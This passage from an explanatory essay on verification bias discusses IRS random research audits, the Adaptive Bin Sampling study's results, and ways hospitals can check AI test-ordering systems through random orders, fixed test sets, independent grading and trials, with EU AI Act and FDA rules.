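*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs. Operational audits examine specific issues in returns that seem likely to understate the tax owed. The National Research Program instead draws a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, with different sampling rates for different kinds of taxpayer, and examines each return almost line by line. The IRS uses these research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. One recent estimate put the gap at $441 billion.

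The research audits also supply the training data for a scoring formula that helps the IRS select operational audits. The IRS doesn't train the formula on those operational audits, so the formula can't reinforce its own mistakes as a policing model can. But the random sample has been shrinking, and critics object that random audits burden people who paid what they owed.

Henderson and colleagues, from three universities and the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap. They ran simulations on research audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the audit results a year later, and then had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns.

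Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts the underpayment on each return and sorts the returns into groups by predicted amount. It picks from the high groups more often, but chooses at random within each group. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, and the estimate weights each audited return by the inverse of that chance. In the table of results, "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimate's error across repeated runs.

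| How the method chose returns | Tax found | Bias of estimate | Spread of estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random, model makes the estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same choices, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
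| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the cases with the highest predictions raised the most money but gave a badly biased estimate. Choosing about a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias by more than half and reduced revenue by about 5%. Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all of the bias for a similar loss of revenue.

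The unbiased estimates varied a lot, though. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error was just under 10% for the model's biased estimate with some random audits and about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, so the biased estimate would usually be closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. That makes sense for an official statistic, but a hospital that mainly wants early warning of a problem might reasonably prefer the biased estimate because it varies less.

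Another method favoured tax returns the model was uncertain about. It audited people with higher incomes than the method that followed predictions alone, but it raised no more money. Its estimate was also about 15% off, so choosing cases by the model's uncertainty is not a substitute for choosing them at random.

The experiment may also overstate how well the methods that rely on predictions perform. They chose from a sample that the IRS had already drawn at random, and its make-up changed every year, so even the method that followed predictions alone was exposed to a wide variety of returns. Henderson and colleagues warn that this method might explore too little in a larger population.

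Random selection doesn't ensure that auditors find everything. Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that the IRS adjusts its estimates for underreporting that examiners failed to detect. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate for individual taxpayers from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Examiners therefore missed nearly half of the estimated underreporting even in the research audits, and the IRS had not analysed why.

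AI models now also help select the sample of tax returns that the IRS audits for research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap*. The sample can still serve as an independent check if every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If a model could exclude the returns it rated safe, the IRS could no longer find out whether those ratings were correct.

### Random variation in what the system orders

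An audit can show that a system missed a case, but not which of its usual tests would have caught it earlier. To find out, a hospital can add a little randomness to the system's orders. For example, the software might order a blood test for 5% of the patients for whom it would normally skip it, and record that probability in the file.

Random selection provides the positivity that old records often lack and that the correction for policing data also needs. It removes hidden reasons for testing, because a doctor's impression of the patient doesn't affect who is selected.

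Suppose the policy would skip the blood test for 10,000 patients, and 2% of them would have an abnormal result. Testing 5% of the 10,000 means 500 tests and about ten abnormal results, which gives an estimate of the abnormal rate accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Testing 1% gives a margin of 2.7 points, which is too wide to be much use.

The file should also record the software version, the options it had, and whether the clinician followed the recommendation. Clinicians will sometimes refuse a random test because of how the patient looks. Analysts should therefore compare patients by what the software recommended, since clinicians' unrecorded reasons would bias a comparison between those who had the test and those who didn't. The file should mark random orders as random, so that a later model doesn't treat them as signs that a doctor was worried.

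The method works less well for sequences of tests. If software adds each of three tests with a 5% chance, only one patient in 8,000 gets all three by chance. A hospital that wants to evaluate a three-test plan should assign the whole plan at random. Adding tests at random produces test results but not diagnoses, so somebody still has to find out who was ill.

### A fixed minimum set of observations

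A hospital can also require the same few tests for every patient with a certain complaint, whatever the system suggests. For example, it might require a heart tracing and a troponin test for every emergency patient with chest pain.

This protects patients when the system settles on acid reflux too early. It also makes a one-sided file easier to spot, because a reviewer who knows that every patient had a tracing will notice if it is missing. And once every patient gets a test, an order for it no longer indicates how worried the doctor was. The National Research Program has some of the same benefits because it examines nearly every line of a return instead of only the suspicious ones.

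In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, doctors seem to have overlooked the danger in high-risk patients who had no ECG. A required minimum set of observations that included an ECG would have given those doctors another chance to recognise it.

The cost grows quickly if the rule covers too many people. At the costs and cascade rates that Ganguli and colleagues measured, giving a heart tracing to 10,000 older people at routine check-ups would cost about $327,000 and lead to about 610 extra tests, procedures, visits and diagnoses. The set of tests should also be short, because each added test brings more false alarms.

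A minimum set leaves out whatever its writers didn't foresee. A rule for chest pain doesn't apply to someone whose heart attack causes only nausea, so it can lead to the same overreliance on the textbook symptom as the doctors' habit.

### Separating ordering from grading

When a system's owner also measures its accuracy, the owner can raise the score by choosing which cases to count and how hard to look for errors. A hospital can prevent this by having people with no stake in the result grade the system. These graders should receive a list of all cases as they arrive, including those the system later declines, and decide which ones get a reference test. They should also judge each case before they see the system's conclusion.

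Even a small independent review can expose a large problem. In the earlier fraud example, reviewers who saw one-sided files confirmed 115 claims as fraudulent, although 35 were honest. If an investigator with full access to the evidence reopened 30 of the 115 at random, they would find about nine honest claims.

The review takes time from experts, who are often scarce. It works only if the graders' mistakes are independent of the system's. A second copy of the same language model, for example, may misread the same scan in the same way. An independent grader also can't judge a scan that nobody ordered, so independent grading works best together with random audits.

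### Trials that count later harm

A trial is the best way to find out whether a system's testing makes patients better off. Researchers would randomly assign patients to testing chosen by the system or by doctors, then follow everyone for the same length of time, including those who had no tests. The DISCHARGE trial made a similar comparison for one decision, whether a patient's first test should be CT or an angiogram.

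The trial needs to count later illness, procedures, complications and deaths, because counting diagnoses alone would be misleading. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease in 60 of every 1,000 patients in the AI group and 50 of every 1,000 in the comparison group. The extra ten may be patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed, or cases of overdiagnosis. If they are missed cases, similar patients in the comparison group should eventually develop symptoms and be diagnosed, closing a gap that overdiagnosis would leave in place. Deaths and emergency admissions are especially useful measures because they become known whether or not anybody ordered a test.

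Assigning individual patients can blur the comparison. A doctor may learn from the system's suggestions and use them for patients in the other group, or extra scans for one group may lengthen the queue for both. Assigning whole clinics avoids much of this, but patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so the trial needs more of them. The number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

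where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. With 200 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is almost three. The earlier figure of 4,800 patients per group becomes about 14,000, or just over 70 clinics per group.

A trial also tests one version of a system, which the developer may soon replace. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if a model updates after every patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient. They suggest checking each prediction as its outcome arrives and validating the updating process as a whole. But this requires an outcome for every prediction, and if the system decides who gets tested, some outcomes may be missing.

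### The ethical objection to random testing

A doctor is supposed to order a test because it is likely to help the patient, but a random test is ordered without that reason. The patient gives blood, receives radiation or waits anxiously for a result, while the benefit goes mainly to later patients and the company that sells the system. If the system's estimates are right, adding a test at random is overtesting by definition, and skipping a recommended one at random is undertesting. Patients who trust their doctor may never suspect that chance played a part, so they can't object.

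Random audits can do considerable harm. In a group where 0.3% of people are ill, 300 random tests with a specificity of 95% would reach about one ill person and give about 15 healthy people a false alarm. If the reference test were an angiogram, 300 random audits would cause major complications in about six people, at the 1.9% rate seen in the DISCHARGE trial. Henderson and colleagues note that a tax audit that finds nothing can seem unfair and may make people less compliant afterwards.

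Patients are also at risk when nobody checks, as the neglected group was. This is a good reason to check somehow, but it doesn't justify using a patient without consent or choosing a dangerous method when a safer one exists.

Hospitals could restrict random testing to low-risk tests. For example, a laboratory can often run an extra measurement on blood already drawn from the patient, without drawing more. But a false alarm can still lead to a series of follow-up tests, and a low-risk test is often not accurate enough to settle the diagnosis.

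Another possibility is to randomise only when the decision is close. In the group with 1% prevalence, the test in the worked example was worth 0.0405 units. If it costs 0.04 units, ordering or skipping it makes almost no difference to the patient's expected welfare. But randomising only close decisions finds only errors near the threshold. In the acid reflux example, the system's estimate was too low for the decision to look close. Patients like that would never enter the random sample, even though the system's mistake matters most for them.

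Following patients through existing records requires no extra tests, and it revealed many later cancers in the UK mammogram study. But it can miss diseases without symptoms and patients who go to another hospital. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that routine records tend to have poorer quality and more missing data than studies designed for research.

These replies are more convincing together. A hospital can follow all its patients through records, add random low-risk tests for diseases that records would miss, and ask for explicit consent before any random test that could injure someone. Volunteers may differ from other patients, so estimates from the riskier tests will be less reliable, but that is better than injuring people who never agreed to take part.

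### EU and US rules

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

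Article 15 leaves the choice of remedy to the developer. Its wording also may not cover a common feedback loop, in which a model stays fixed after release but its choices shape the data used to train the next version.

Some systems that choose evidence may not count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only perform a preparatory task for one of the listed assessments, provided they pose no significant risk of harm (*CHAPTER III*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A company might argue that selecting documents for an official is only preparation, even though the selection can decide the outcome. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so many systems that choose evidence should still count as high-risk.

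The Act also requires companies to monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. But a company can report only the harm it knows about, and it may never learn of a patient whom its system wrongly sent home. The recital on monitoring in the AI Act Explorer says this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement, which may include the records that a policing loop distorts.

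The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a significant change to software that counts as a medical device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can get approval in advance for planned changes, including retraining. In the December 2024 version, since reissued, FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data, explaining how experts determine the true diagnosis, and monitoring performance after release. A company should not release an update that fails the performance criteria it set beforehand.

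These are sensible safeguards against a bad update, but they don't necessarily prevent verification bias. The FDA recommends test data that represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity. A data set can match those patients on all of these characteristics and still contain few of the people an earlier version wrongly cleared, because nobody diagnosed them.

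Software that recommends tests may not count as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is exempt if it works from ordinary medical information instead of images or signals, supports the professional's judgement without replacing it, and lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives an example of exempt software that analyses a patient's symptoms and produces a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. Software that uses heart tracing reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks is a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports urgent decisions. Software that lists tests for an emergency patient with chest pain would probably be a device too, but software that lists tests for someone who has felt tired for months could be exempt.

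The exemption recently widened. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that FDA's 2022 guidance required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software therefore recommends only that one. Software that names just one next test may therefore also avoid the device rules.

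The FDA recommends that exempt software alert doctors when expected information is missing, which may reveal some gaps in a file. It also recognises that people who rely on software may fail to act when the software doesn't prompt them. But a doctor can't tell from a list of suggested tests how often the software leaves out a test the patient needed.

US rules on public spending come closer to requiring random checks. Henderson and colleagues cite 2018 guidelines that told federal agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A simple random sample of about 1,070 payments achieves that precision whatever the true rate. Later guidelines gave agencies more discretion. The FDA's guidance on decision support software sets no comparable standard for patients whom the software advises doctors not to test.
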